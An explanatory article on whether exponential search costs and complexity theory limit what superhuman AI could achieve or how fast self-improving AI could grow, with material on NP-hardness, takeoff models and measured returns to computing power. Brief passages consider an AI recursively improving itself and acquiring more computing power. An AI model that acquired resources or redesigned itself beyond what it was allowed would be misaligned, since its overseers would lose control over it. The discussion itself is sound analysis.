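# Exponential search costs and diminishing returns to intelligence

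## Search problems and what a doubling of computing power buys

In computer science, a search problem is the task of finding, among many candidate solutions, one that meets a condition or is best by some measure. Examples include finding the shortest delivery route and finding a molecule that binds to a given protein. For many search problems, the computing time needed by the best known methods grows by a constant factor each time the problem grows by one unit. Doubling computing power therefore adds only a fixed amount to the size of the largest problem that can be solved. Some writers have drawn on complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, to conclude that minds far more capable than human ones would achieve little more than people do, or would improve themselves only slowly.

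### Blind search

The usual example is the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest tour that visits every city in a set once and returns to the start, given the distances between the cities. *Computers and Intractability* (Garey and Johnson, 1979), a standard textbook, distinguishes a problem, which is a general question with some values left open, from an instance, which fixes all of those values. Its sample instance has four cities and only three different tours, with lengths of 27, 28 and 29, so the solution is the tour of length 27. The instance size, n, is the number of cities.

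Finding the shortest tour of four cities takes a minute with a pencil. For n cities there are (n−1)!/2 possible tours, where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. Ten cities allow 181,440 tours and twenty allow about 6 × 10^16. A computer that measured a billion tours per second would need nearly two years to check every tour of twenty cities. This method is called brute-force search. It tries candidates one after another, without using the result of one to help with the next.

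A search can be pictured as a tree. The searcher builds a candidate step by step, and at each step has some number of choices, called the branching factor b. The number of steps is the depth d. The first step leads to b partial candidates, each of these leads to b more, and after d steps there are b^d. The shallower layers together add little to this total (about 11% if b is 10), so nearly all the work is in the last layer, and one further step multiplies the work by about b. An average chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead without skipping anything means examining about 1.8 billion sequences, and looking seven ahead means examining about 64 billion. On a salesman's tour, the number of choices falls by one with every city visited, so the number of possible tours depends on a factorial of the number of cities n, but for large n it still grows faster than b^n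 for any fixed b.

### Polynomial and exponential time

Garey and Johnson measure an algorithm's speed by the longest time it takes on any instance of a given size n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, bounds that time. It runs in exponential time if each additional unit of size multiplies the time by a constant c greater than 1, so that the time grows as c^n. (Garey and Johnson use "exponential" more loosely, for anything that no polynomial bounds, but the argument about intelligence depends on the narrower sense.) At a million steps per second, an algorithm that takes n³ steps finishes an instance of size 60 in about a fifth of a second, while one that takes 2^n steps needs 366 centuries. An exponential algorithm can still be faster on small instances. At n = 20, the 2^n algorithm takes one second and an n^5 algorithm takes more than three.

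According to Garey and Johnson, most exponential-time algorithms are variations on exhaustive search, while polynomial-time algorithms generally come from deeper insight into the structure of the problem. For the salesman problem, insight has helped only in part. In 1962, Michael Held and Richard Karp found a method whose running time grows as n² × 2^n, far more slowly than the factorial but still exponentially. More than fifty years later, *An ETH-Tight Exact Algorithm for Euclidean TSP* (de Berg, Bodlaender and colleagues, 2018) listed any improvement on the base of 2 as an open problem.

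### What "NP-hard" means

For many search problems, checking a proposed solution is much easier than finding one. Someone who claims to have a tour shorter than 28 can prove it by listing the cities in order, so that anyone can add up the distances. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, meaning that a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for all the others. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that NP contains such a problem, and Karp added many familiar ones in 1972, including the salesman problem. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem.

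Nobody has proved that a fast algorithm for these problems is impossible, either. Whether P equals NP was still publicly unsettled in late November 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported that most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. A proof that P equals NP might change little in practice. Princeton University's textbook site *Intractability* gives the example of a traveling salesman algorithm that takes 2^100 × n^117 steps, which would settle the question but be too slow to use.

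An NP-hard problem does not necessarily take c^n steps, though the term is often read that way. Even if P and NP differ, the number of steps required could grow faster than every polynomial but slower than c^n for every c above 1, which theorists call subexponential growth. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is a conjecture that rules this out for 3-SAT, the task of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. Under ETH, the number of steps 3-SAT requires in the worst case grows as c^n for some c above 1.

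ETH is now in doubt. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT, which would make the hypothesis false. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reported that OpenAI had verified the proof with Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, but that no independent expert had yet validated it. Two of the researchers who proposed ETH, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, agreed to lead a review with Ryan Williams of MIT. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reported that Anthropic had also announced a disproof. If either proof is correct, 3-SAT does not require the c^n time that the argument about intelligence assumes, and the theorems that use ETH to rule out faster salesman algorithms no longer rule them out. The problems would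 still be NP-hard, and P versus NP would still be open.

### Worst cases and good-enough answers

A worst-case cost of 2^n means that at least one instance of size n takes that long, though typical instances may take far less. Garey and Johnson's example is the simplex method for linear programming (finding the best plan under a set of linear constraints), which takes exponential time on specially built instances but runs quickly on those that arise in practice. In 1979 they thought such methods were rare and said nobody could predict them in advance. Princeton University later gave the example of Chaff, a program that solves many real-world logic problems with 10,000 variables, where brute-force search would face 2^10,000 combinations. Researchers on the salesman problem have largely stopped judging their methods by worst-case guarantees. They compare programs on public collections of test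 instances instead, because the guarantees yield "little practical information", according to a University of Waterloo guide to the problem.

The cost also depends on how good the answer has to be. An exact solution is one that the solver has proved to be the best possible. A heuristic usually finds good solutions and gives no guarantee. Between them lie approximation algorithms, which guarantee a result within a stated margin of the best. What they can achieve on the salesman problem depends on the distances:

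- If the distances can be any numbers at all, de Berg and colleagues note, no polynomial-time approximation algorithm exists unless P equals NP.
- If a direct trip is never longer than a detour, an algorithm by Nicos Christofides guarantees a tour at most 50% longer than the shortest, in polynomial time.
- If the cities are points on a flat map and the distances are straight lines, a computer can get within any chosen margin in polynomial time, although finding the exact optimum is still NP-hard.

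In the last case, running time grows exponentially with the precision required, not with the number of cities. Let ε be the permitted excess length, so that ε = 0.01 allows a tour 1% too long. For n points on a map, *A Gap-ETH-Tight Approximation Scheme for Euclidean TSP* (Kisfaludi-Bak, Nederlof and Węgrzycki, 2020) gives an algorithm that takes time proportional to n log n, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with 1/ε. If ε is fixed, doubling the computing power nearly doubles the number of cities that can be handled. If the number of cities is fixed, doubling the computing power adds only a constant to 1/ε, and halving ε roughly squares the exponential factor. Exponentially diminishing returns therefore affect only the effort to remove the last fraction of a per cent of excess length.

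### The largest instance a budget can solve

Suppose that an instance of size n takes c^n steps and that a computer can carry out C steps in the time available. The largest instance it can solve is the one that uses up the budget:

c^n = C, and therefore n = log C / log c.

Doubling C adds log 2 / log c to the largest solvable n, whatever the starting value of C. If c = 2, the gain is one unit, whether the computer could previously manage n = 30 or n = 3,000. Doubling n requires squaring C, so a computer that starts with a billion steps would need a billion times as many. If every instance takes a × c^n steps, the constant factor a lowers the largest n by log a / log c but doesn't change the gain per doubling.

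If solving a problem of size n takes n^k steps instead, the largest solvable size is n = C^(1/k), and doubling the computing power C multiplies it by 2^(1/k). The gain is therefore proportional to the size the computer could already handle. With k = 3, eight times the computing power doubles n, whatever its starting value.

| Steps needed at size n | Gain from doubling the budget | Gain from a millionfold budget | From n = 100, a millionfold budget reaches |
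|---|---|---|---|
| 2^n | +1 | about +20 | about 120 |
| 1.3^n | about +2.6 | about +53 | about 153 |
| 2^(√n) | +21 (starting at n = 100) | about +796 (starting at n = 100) | about 896 |
| n³ | × 1.26 | × 100 | 10,000 |

Garey and Johnson made the same comparison for a computer a thousand times faster. The speedup adds about 10 to the size of the largest solvable instance if the running time is 2^n, and almost quadruples it if the running time is n^5. Trying every tour is worse than any row of the table. If a computer can just manage 20 cities, a doubling doesn't help, because the twenty-first city multiplies the number of tours by 20. Even a millionfold increase raises the limit only to 24 cities.

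The running time in the 2^(√n) row is neither polynomial nor exponential in the narrow sense. Here n equals the square of log C (with logarithms to base 2), so successive doublings of computing power raise the largest solvable n from 100 to 121, then to 144, then to 169, and each gain is larger than the one before. De Berg and colleagues gave an exact algorithm with this kind of growth for cities on a flat map, though its exponent includes a constant that the table sets to 1. Their proof that no algorithm can do substantially better depends on ETH, but the algorithm itself does not. So although the flat-map problem is NP-hard, the gain per doubling on it is not fixed.

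When a search really does take c^n steps, each doubling of computing power raises the largest solvable n by a fixed amount. If computing power doubles every two years, that n therefore rises at a steady rate. Progress slows when each doubling becomes harder to obtain than the last.

### Computing power, method and intelligence

Computing power, C in the formula, is the number of steps a machine can carry out with its hardware in the time allowed. The method, or algorithm, determines which calculations the machine uses to solve a problem (Sherry and Thompson, 2021, *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*), and therefore whether the number of steps needed grows as 2^n, 1.3^n or n³. A better method can help far more than additional computing power. If a machine can just reach n = 100 with a method that takes 2^n steps, it can reach n = 264 with one that takes 1.3^n steps. Reaching 264 with the old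 method would take about 2 × 10^49 times as much computing power.

A better tree search method has a lower effective branching factor, which is the branching factor at which a blind search to the same depth would examine the same number of positions. A search to depth 12 that examines a million positions has an effective branching factor of about 3.2, however many moves the rules allow.

The formula has no term for intelligence, in the sense of success over a wide range of tasks. *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay from the investment firm Pebblebed, treats this as a reason to drop the word. Complexity theory has theorems about hard problems but none about intelligence, and its limits apply to any computer, however clever its program. That is correct, though the central limits are still conjectures. But a limit that applies to every solver does not measure the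 gap between two solvers. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson makes this point in a passage that the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes at length. He argues that P versus NP has no bearing on how humans and machines compare, because a machine could outdo people simply by having better imperfect heuristics.

The same essay quotes an example from the writer Ramez Naam that conflates the three ideas. Naam supposes that designing a mind is an N² problem. He writes that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. The figure comes from the formula for polynomial problems. A budget of 2 allows a size of √2, or about 1.41, which is 70% of 2. The calculation treats the AI's intelligence as the budget C and its successor's as the instance size n, and it keeps the method fixed. But Naam defines intelligence as the ability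 to do AI research and development, much of which consists of finding better methods. An AI that was good at this would change the N² itself, which the calculation doesn't account for.

The essay also quotes Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, who describes intelligence as a constellation of tasks of widely differing complexity. He sees this as a reason to expect that people will always have work that machines cannot do. It is equally a reason to doubt that any single row of the table could describe the return on greater intelligence.

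## The argument from exponential difficulty, premise by premise

Several writers have argued from the cost of hard problems that highly intelligent machines will achieve less than others hope or fear. Ramez Naam, a science fiction writer, made this argument in two guest posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog in 2014. Edward Felten, a computer scientist, made it in January 2018 on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. Both concluded that self-improving AI would improve slowly. Nathan Myhrvold, and Keith Adams in the Pebblebed essay on hardness, made a different claim, that hard problems will limit what any machine can do, however intelligent it is. Slow self-improvement could still produce a machine with enormous advantages over people, so evidence for slow improvement does not show that superhuman intelligence would be of little use.

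### Naam's analogy with chemistry

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam replies to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who predicted in 1993 that machines would design more intelligent machines in less and less time. Naam argues that most real-world problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. His example is computational chemistry. To model a molecule exactly, a chemist has to solve the Schrödinger equation. For more than a few electrons, this takes so long that nobody attempts it, so chemists use approximations. The fastest and least accurate approximations take time proportional to N², where N is the size of the system. Computational chemistry is still hard, even though a dollar now buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s.

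If the computing time for the exact calculation grows as 2^N, a trillion times more computing power adds about 40 to the largest manageable N, whereas it multiplies that N by a million for an approximate calculation whose time grows as N². Chemistry remains hard at N² largely because the fast methods can give wrong answers, as Naam says himself, and running the same method on a faster computer doesn't correct them.

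Naam applied the N² cost to the design of minds by analogy, and concluded that an AI would design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. Readers objected that a more intelligent designer should do at least as well as its own designers did. Naam agreed that he had divided by the square root of 2 when he should have multiplied. In his updated post, the first successor is 40% more intelligent than the AI that designed it, the second is 19% more intelligent than the first, and the series levels off at twice the intelligence of the original AI.

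The corrected figures assume that a mind of intelligence I supplies I units of effort, and that a team of intelligence 1 has just managed to build an AI of intelligence 2. If the effort needed grows as the square of the new AI's intelligence, an AI of intelligence I can build a successor of intelligence 2√I. Starting from 2, the successors have intelligence 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, and the series approaches 4. The 70% figure did not account for the team having already built an AI of intelligence 2 with one unit of effort.

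In his second post, Naam published a chart by a reader, Paul Baumbart, that traced the process under other assumptions. Naam concluded that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway. He is right under the rule above, but intelligence can still reach a very high level before it stops growing. If effort grows as intelligence to the power 1.5, the ceiling is 8 times the intelligence of the original team. If it grows as intelligence to the power 1.1, the ceiling is 2,048 times. With exponential difficulty, which Naam considered quite likely, the ceiling is just over 3 times.

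The ceiling depends on the odd assumption that each machine designs its successor from scratch. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern Branwen points out that an AI could copy itself with almost no effort and get a design as good as its own. Starting from that copy, it only has to work on the improvement. Going from I to I + 1 takes (I + 1)² − I² = 2I + 1 units of effort, and a machine of intelligence I supplies I units per period, so each step takes a little over two periods. Intelligence then rises at a nearly steady rate and never reaches a ceiling. Under exponential difficulty, each step takes longer than the last, but there is still no ceiling. Branwen also objects that Naam keeps computing power fixed, although an intelligent agent could acquire more.

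Naam also cites Intel, which used tens of thousands of people, and probably millions of processor cores, to design better processors. The result was a roughly constant doubling time, with no sudden takeoff. A constant doubling time is still exponential growth, which is faster than the square rule allows. Intel could also hire more people and buy more machines over time, so its history is weak evidence about a designer with fixed resources.

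### Felten's model of slow growth

Felten started with computer chess, plotting the Elo ratings of chess programs from the 1980s onwards. Elo measures playing strength, and a fixed gap in points corresponds to a fixed ratio of expected scores, so a player 100 points ahead expects to score about 64%. The ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and the performance of algorithms both grew exponentially.

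Felten then asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. A machine's performance as a designer would grow only with the logarithm of its intelligence. Writing I for intelligence and t for time, he assumed that the rate of improvement is proportional to log I:

dI/dt = k log I

Since log I changes slowly, intelligence after a time T is roughly proportional to T log T, which grows only slightly faster than linearly. Between T = 1,000 and T = 2,000, T log T grows by a factor of 2.2, while a straight line through the origin would double. If design performance were proportional to I itself, the equation would be dI/dt = kI and growth would be exponential.

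Felten thought it very plausible, though not certain, that machine design resembles chess, and he placed the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion. Even on his assumption, improvement continues indefinitely and speeds up slightly, because log I keeps rising. His model therefore allows for a machine far more intelligent than people, given enough time. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, also doubts the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion, but he draws on measured returns to research and computing power.

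The time each round of improvement takes also matters. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of such feedback loops, describes a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. It concludes that growth can become infinite in finite time only if the time per round rapidly approaches zero. In a 2014 reply to Naam, the software writer and novelist William Hertling gave an example of how long a round might take. He imagined an AI that occupied 10,000 computers and tested 1,000 ideas for improving itself, one after another, with 12 hours of training and checking for each. A single round would take 1.4 years.

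AI development itself now provides some evidence. In September 2026, Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. A little later METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a study of the AI company Anthropic. It found that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, as Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. Critics objected that Anthropic had redacted much of the data and that its spending on computing was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. A doubled pace would fit either a loop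 too weak to sustain itself or the early stage of a stronger one.

Few people in this dispute think slow self-improvement would make superhuman AI unimportant. Naam calls the arrival of human-level digital minds "a big deal". Hertling agreed that there would be no sudden takeoff, but argued that the number of copies would matter. He estimated that there are a few thousand strong human chess players at most, while millions of computers can run the best chess program. If computing power doubles every 18 months, an AI that needs 10,000 computers at first will need 100 ten years later and one ten years after that. Noah Smith, who published Naam's 2026 essay, wrote in its introduction that the AI of 2040 will look godlike whether or not there is an intelligence explosion.

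### The five premises

The claim that even a finished superhuman mind would gain little needs a longer argument, which its defenders have mostly only outlined. Myhrvold is confident that people will keep their work, partly because of proofs that some mathematical problems will always be challenging or impossible for computers. He named chess and Go as examples of what machines had already mastered. Branwen replies that these games are hard in the same sense that Myhrvold thinks will protect mathematicians. Go, played on boards of any size, is at least as hard as any problem in NP and possibly harder, yet programs beat the best human players. Mathematics has also proved less safe from computers than Myhrvold expected. Noahpinion quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote in late 2026 that an AI had taken 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions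 in mathematics.

Branwen wrote out the whole argument in order to reject it. Slightly shortened, it has five premises.

| | Premise | Kind of claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent are computationally hard. | About the world, though theorems establish which general problems are NP-hard | Evidence that most of the value lies in tasks with fast methods or easy instances |
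| 2 | An agent can solve a hard task only when the instance is small. | Mathematical for exact solutions in the worst case, if certain conjectures hold; otherwise about the world | A fast algorithm, or large instances that programs solve in practice |
| 3 | The best agent therefore solves only slightly larger instances than other agents do. | Mathematical if all agents use the same c^n method on similar budgets; otherwise about the world | An agent with a lower c or a vastly larger budget |
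| 4 | Solving a slightly larger instance brings only a slightly larger reward. | About the world | Tasks on which a small improvement wins the whole prize |
| 5 | Slightly larger rewards make little difference over time. | About the world | Gains that an agent can reinvest |

Branwen considers the argument valid, meaning that its conclusion follows if its premises are true. But he thinks every premise is questionable or false, and the argument needs all of them to be true.

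One premise is that most important tasks are hard. Branwen's examples include the travelling salesman problem, theorem proving, playing Go and training neural networks. Naam lists the travelling salesman problem, the modelling of quantum systems and some cases of protein folding. These lists are suggestive, but they name general problems, while an agent only meets particular instances, which may be easy. Any problem solvable in polynomial time can be written as an instance of 3-SAT, which is NP-hard. In this sense, even multiplying two numbers is an instance of an NP-hard problem, yet it remains easy. To support the premise, someone would have to examine the tasks people and organisations actually spend their effort on and find out how hard they are.

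The statement that the best agent is only slightly ahead depends on the size of the problem and the agents' methods, although it resembles the formula for the largest instance that a budget can solve. When the running time is 2^n, a millionfold larger budget adds 20 to n, which is an increase of less than 1% from 3,000 but of two-thirds from 30. The formula also applies only if both agents use the same method. At any given budget, an agent with a 1.3^n method can solve instances 2.6 times as large as an agent with a 2^n method can, so the absolute gap widens as budgets grow. Branwen adds that specialised chips and carefully optimised code can speed up a program by several orders of magnitude without any change in the method.

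The two premises about reward have no mathematical content, because a running time of 2^n measures how much computation it takes to find an answer, not how valuable the answer is. In a race or an auction, a competitor who is only slightly ahead can win everything, and small gains can compound when an agent reinvests them.

Branwen's version also needs the premise that if each AI has only small effects, all AIs together do too. This is false as arithmetic, since a million small effects can add up to a large one, but it could still hold if the efforts of many AIs overlapped. Naam offers some support for that in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, which reviews experiments where many AI agents work in parallel. He reports that extra agents help to solve many problems faster, but that the gains on harder problems diminish very quickly and may stop altogether. He also says that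 the experimental data are thin. If he is right, a million copies would not amount to one much deeper thinker, though they could still do the ordinary work of a million people.

### Where blind search enters

If P differs from NP, any algorithm guaranteed to find the shortest tour in the traveling salesman problem must take more than polynomial time on some instances. The argument about a finished mind needs the much stronger claim that, on the instances an agent actually meets, finding any answer worth having takes about c^n steps, whatever the agent knows. No theorem establishes this. Even exponential growth in the number of steps requires an assumption like the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is now in doubt.

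The stronger statement would be roughly true of an agent that searched blindly. When a brute-force search has to prove that no better candidate exists, it takes about the same time on every instance of a given size, because it ignores whatever makes some instances easier than others. Its typical case is therefore as slow as its worst case. An agent that learns from failed candidates or recognises familiar patterns can finish one instance in seconds and remain stuck on another of the same size for years, so a worst-case theorem is a poor predictor of its usual running time. None of the five premises mentions brute-force search, but the claim that hard tasks are solvable only at small sizes depends on the agent searching that way.

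Branwen cites an example from Jussi Rintanen's work on automated planning. Rintanen's program translates a planning task into a list of logical conditions, then looks for true-or-false values that satisfy them. One satellite-scheduling task produced nearly 20 million variables and 70 million conditions. A brute-force search would have had 2 to the power of 20 million combinations to consider. The program found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation, without having to undo a choice. Rintanen describes this as an extreme case, and planning problems of this kind have a great deal of structure that a solver can exploit. The example shows that the number of variables alone is not enough to predict how long a solution will take, but not that logical problems with 20 million variables are generally easy.

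A proven limit on a general problem can fail to apply to a narrower task, as sorting shows. A program that sorts a list by comparing items in pairs needs a number of comparisons proportional to n log n in the worst case, which is at least 18 million for a million items. But a program sorting a million people by age in whole years can make one pass through the list, put each person in the pile for their age, and then read off the piles in order, without ever comparing two people.

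An agent can also change the task. Branwen gives the example of a warehouse robot that navigates worse than a human worker. The operator can put barcodes on the floor so that the robot can always locate itself without having to recognise its surroundings. He similarly answers Naam's example of protein folding by citing AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind that was trained on known protein structures and predicts a protein's shape without simulating how it folds.

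Not every task allows such a workaround. Approximate answers can be wrong, which Naam notes is a serious problem for an AI redesigning itself. Engineers can simplify a warehouse by putting barcodes on its floor, but they can't simplify a disease that way. How much of the exponential difficulty remains therefore has to be assessed for each task.

### Hardness as a measure

Aaronson argues that a machine needs only better heuristics than people have, but he grants that P ≠ NP is highly relevant to AI, since it would limit all classical digital computation and plausibly human brains as well. He also thinks that a proof that P = NP might hasten a robot uprising but would not guarantee one.

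Adams draws a more hopeful conclusion from the limits that machines and people share. In the Pebblebed essay, he argues that hard problems surround machines just as they surround people, and that engineers could build barriers out of them, as cryptographers already do. He also defends complexity theory as the only precise tool available, whereas predictions about superintelligence rest on thought experiments. Adams notes that some people who fear AI want to halt research or even set up a world authority to suppress it. He says anyone who proposes such drastic measures should offer a formalism at least as rigorous as complexity theory.

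The demand is fair, and Aaronson's remark does not meet it. No theorem predicts how good a machine's heuristics will be or how far they will outperform human ones. Critics of the complexity argument are therefore also making empirical claims, and they need evidence just as its defenders do. But the precise results of complexity theory concern a different quantity from the one in dispute.

Cryptography is the best case for Adams, because the theory fits the task closely. The designer picks a key at random so that no instance is likely to be easy, and an attacker who finds a nearly correct key gains nothing. Few tasks in nature have either feature. Even in cryptography, an attacker can often avoid the hard problem. Branwen lists methods revealed in documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. Most of them did not require the agency to break the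 cipher. It intercepted computers in the post and bugged them, tapped the private cables between data centres, and obtained keys by theft or court order.

Branwen writes that anyone who wants to derive a limit on AI from computing resources would have to trace how better algorithms and more data improve performance on a range of tasks, how easily an AI could get more resources, and what economic, military or social consequences would follow. He doesn't propose a rival theory of what intelligence can achieve.

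## Measured returns to computing power, and the scales used to measure them

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) provide some measurements of the kind Branwen asks for. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, they collected records of computers' performance and the computing power they used in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. In all five domains, each tenfold increase in computing power went with a roughly fixed gain in performance, which resembles the fixed gain per doubling in an exponential search. This result has become a standard piece of evidence against an intelligence explosion.

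### Gains per tenfold increase

For each domain, Thompson and colleagues fitted a straight line:

P = a + g × log₁₀ C

P is performance, C is computing power, and g is the gain from ten times as much of it.

| Domain | Measure of performance | Observations | Gain per tenfold increase | Variation the line accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 31 | 242 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 104 | 246 points | 49% |
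| Weather, three days ahead | Average error in temperature | 22 | 0.33 °F less | 94% |
| Protein folding | Similarity to the true structure, from 0 to 100 | 5 | 6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Share of exploratory offshore wells that succeed | 33 | 43 percentage points | 85% |

The chess data run from 1957 to 2019. Ratings up to 2006 come from games against people, and later ratings come from the World Computer Chess Championship because the programs had become too strong for human opponents. For chess, computing power means the number of positions examined per second. The Go data start in 1990, since little is known about the machines that ran earlier programs. The weather data come from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), whose three-day temperature forecasts were wrong by an average of 5.8 °F in 1972 and 3.0 °F in 2017. The average error of forecasts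 for four to seven days ahead fell at nearly the same rate, by 0.30 to 0.36 °F per tenfold increase in computing power.

The other two results rest on much less data. About 200 papers on protein folding yielded only five usable figures for computing power. For oil, Thompson and colleagues had meant to study four companies but kept only BP, because two of the others had too few data points and Chevron's success rate jumped implausibly between 0 and 100%. They also estimated that drilling success falls by 14 percentage points a year as companies use up the easy sites. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. Taken literally, the estimates imply that this growth raised the success rate by 228 percentage points while depletion lowered it by 294. A success rate cannot change by more than 100 points, so the figure of 43 points is not a usable forecast of what more computing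 would bring.

The same paper also fits power laws, in which performance grows as C^γ, where C is computing power. The exponents γ lie between 0.02 and 0.11, whereas estimates of the corresponding exponent for physical capital's effect on national output are 0.25 to 0.4. For chess and Go, γ means little because the Elo scale has no true zero. Adding 1,000 to every rating would lower γ without changing any prediction about games.

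### Hardware and methods that improve together

Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power explains 49% to 94% of the variation in performance. "Explains" is a statistical term here and does not imply cause. When two quantities both rise steadily, the slope of one against the other is close to the ratio of their growth rates, whatever the cause. Chess programs gained 37.6 Elo points a year while their computing power grew by 0.14 of a tenfold step a year, a ratio of 269 points per tenfold step, which is not far from the fitted 242. The slope would be the same if better algorithms had produced half of each year's gain. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge this in their conclusion, where they credit computing power together with the changes in algorithms needed to use it.

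One check is to compare changes from one observation to the next instead of levels. On this test the gain in chess falls from 242 points to 93, and computing power explains only 3% of the variation. The two chess figures are only roughly comparable, because the first comes from 31 observations and the second from 82. The gain in Go falls only to 209 points. The oil figure halves, and the three-day weather figure drops to 0.21 °F. For longer forecasts the effect is too small to distinguish from zero. Thompson and colleagues argue that the test is severe, because programmers may need years to take full advantage of new hardware.

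Thompson and colleagues rely on engineers' own experiments to establish cause and effect. NOAA can test whether twice the computing power would help by letting a calculation that must normally finish in one hour run for two. When IBM's engineers planned Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, they expected about 200 Elo points from each tenfold increase in speed. That is good evidence that hardware alone can produce most of the fitted gain. But software alone can also produce large gains. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern chess program, which needs to examine far fewer positions, would have reached Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 personal computer, whereas Deep Blue used 480 specialised processors.

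### Thorstad's argument from sublinear growth

Thorstad uses these results to argue against the singularity hypothesis, the claim that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. One of his five reasons for doubting it is that intelligence grows less than proportionally with quantities such as processing speed and memory. He takes the results from the five domains to show that exponential growth in computing power yields linear improvement at best.

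Thorstad also considers transistor counts. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which he expects many readers to find implausible. He says anyone who accepts the figure has to explain what "intelligence" means in it, and why an increase of that kind should give a machine extraordinary powers.

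He holds that advocates of an intelligence explosion bear a burden of proof they have not met, but he doesn't hold that such an explosion is physically impossible. The measurements in the five domains also don't show how much each unit of performance is worth.

The transistor comparison is a fair objection to strict proportionality, but it doesn't show which relation should replace it. If intelligence grows with the logarithm of computing power, exponential growth in hardware produces linear growth in intelligence. If intelligence grows as a fractional power of computing power, such as C^0.6, exponential growth in hardware produces slower exponential growth in intelligence. Both relations are sublinear. In chess, which one fits depends on the scale used to measure playing strength.

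### From rating points to odds

The Elo system predicts the score of player A against player B from their ratings, R_A and R_B:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

E is A's expected score per game, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½. Dividing A's expected score by B's gives the odds:

E / (1 − E) = 10^((R_A − R_B)/400)

A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in odds.

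At 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, the odds are multiplied by 10^(242/400), or about 4. A program that was level with its opponent would go from an expected score of 50% to 80%. A second tenfold increase would take it to 94%, and a third to 98.5%. With the lower estimate of 93 points, the first increase would take it only to 63%. What a player gains also depends heavily on the starting point:

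| Expected score before | After a gain of 242 points | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 2.9 |
| 10% | 30.9% | 20.9 |
| 50% | 80.1% | 30.1 |
| 90% | 97.3% | 7.3 |
| 99% | 99.75% | 0.75 |

The same gain in Elo rating greatly improves a player's chances in an even contest but barely changes them if the player already wins almost every game. The linearity of the ratings does not show which of these situations a superhuman machine would be in.

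On the odds scale, strength in chess grows as C^0.6, where C is computing power. At the fitted slope, a 33-million-fold increase in computing power would add about 1,800 Elo points, which multiplies the odds by about 35,000. Thorstad's term "sublinear" still applies because 35,000 is far below 33 million, but "exponential in, linear out" no longer describes the relationship on this scale.

The gap between the best person and the best program is also small when expressed in computing power. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating, the highest any human player has reached, was 2882, while the leading program in 2021 had a rating of 3547. The difference of 665 points is less than three tenfold increases at the fitted slope, yet the formula gives Carlsen an expected score of only 2%. (This is approximate, since people and programs earn their ratings against different opponents.)

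### Choosing between equivalent scales

Felten's readers had raised the same objection to his graph of chess ratings. He answered in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) by defining ExpElo, the exponential of the Elo rating. The ratio of two players' ExpElo ratings gives exactly the same predictions as the difference between their Elo ratings, and chess programs improve exponentially on the ExpElo scale. Taking the exponential turns any measure that grows linearly into one that grows exponentially, and taking the logarithm does the reverse.

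Felten still thinks that Elo is the natural measure of skill at chess. Chess officials adopted it long before anyone was arguing about AI, and the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide. These facts are good evidence that Elo matches the way players talk about skill, but not evidence of how much a point is worth to someone who wants to win.

His other observation is harder to answer. Perfect play sets a ceiling that no rating on either scale can pass. If games last fifty moves, a program that makes one wrong move in a hundred plays about half of them without error. It therefore scores at least 25% against a perfect opponent, which puts it at most about 200 points below the ceiling. Princeton CITP cites an estimate by the computer scientist Ken Regan that the ceiling is around 3600, made when the best programs were already between 3400 and 3500. Near the top, the conversion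 into odds also loses much of its meaning. The strongest programs would draw nearly every game from the normal starting position, so tournament organisers have them start from unbalanced ones.

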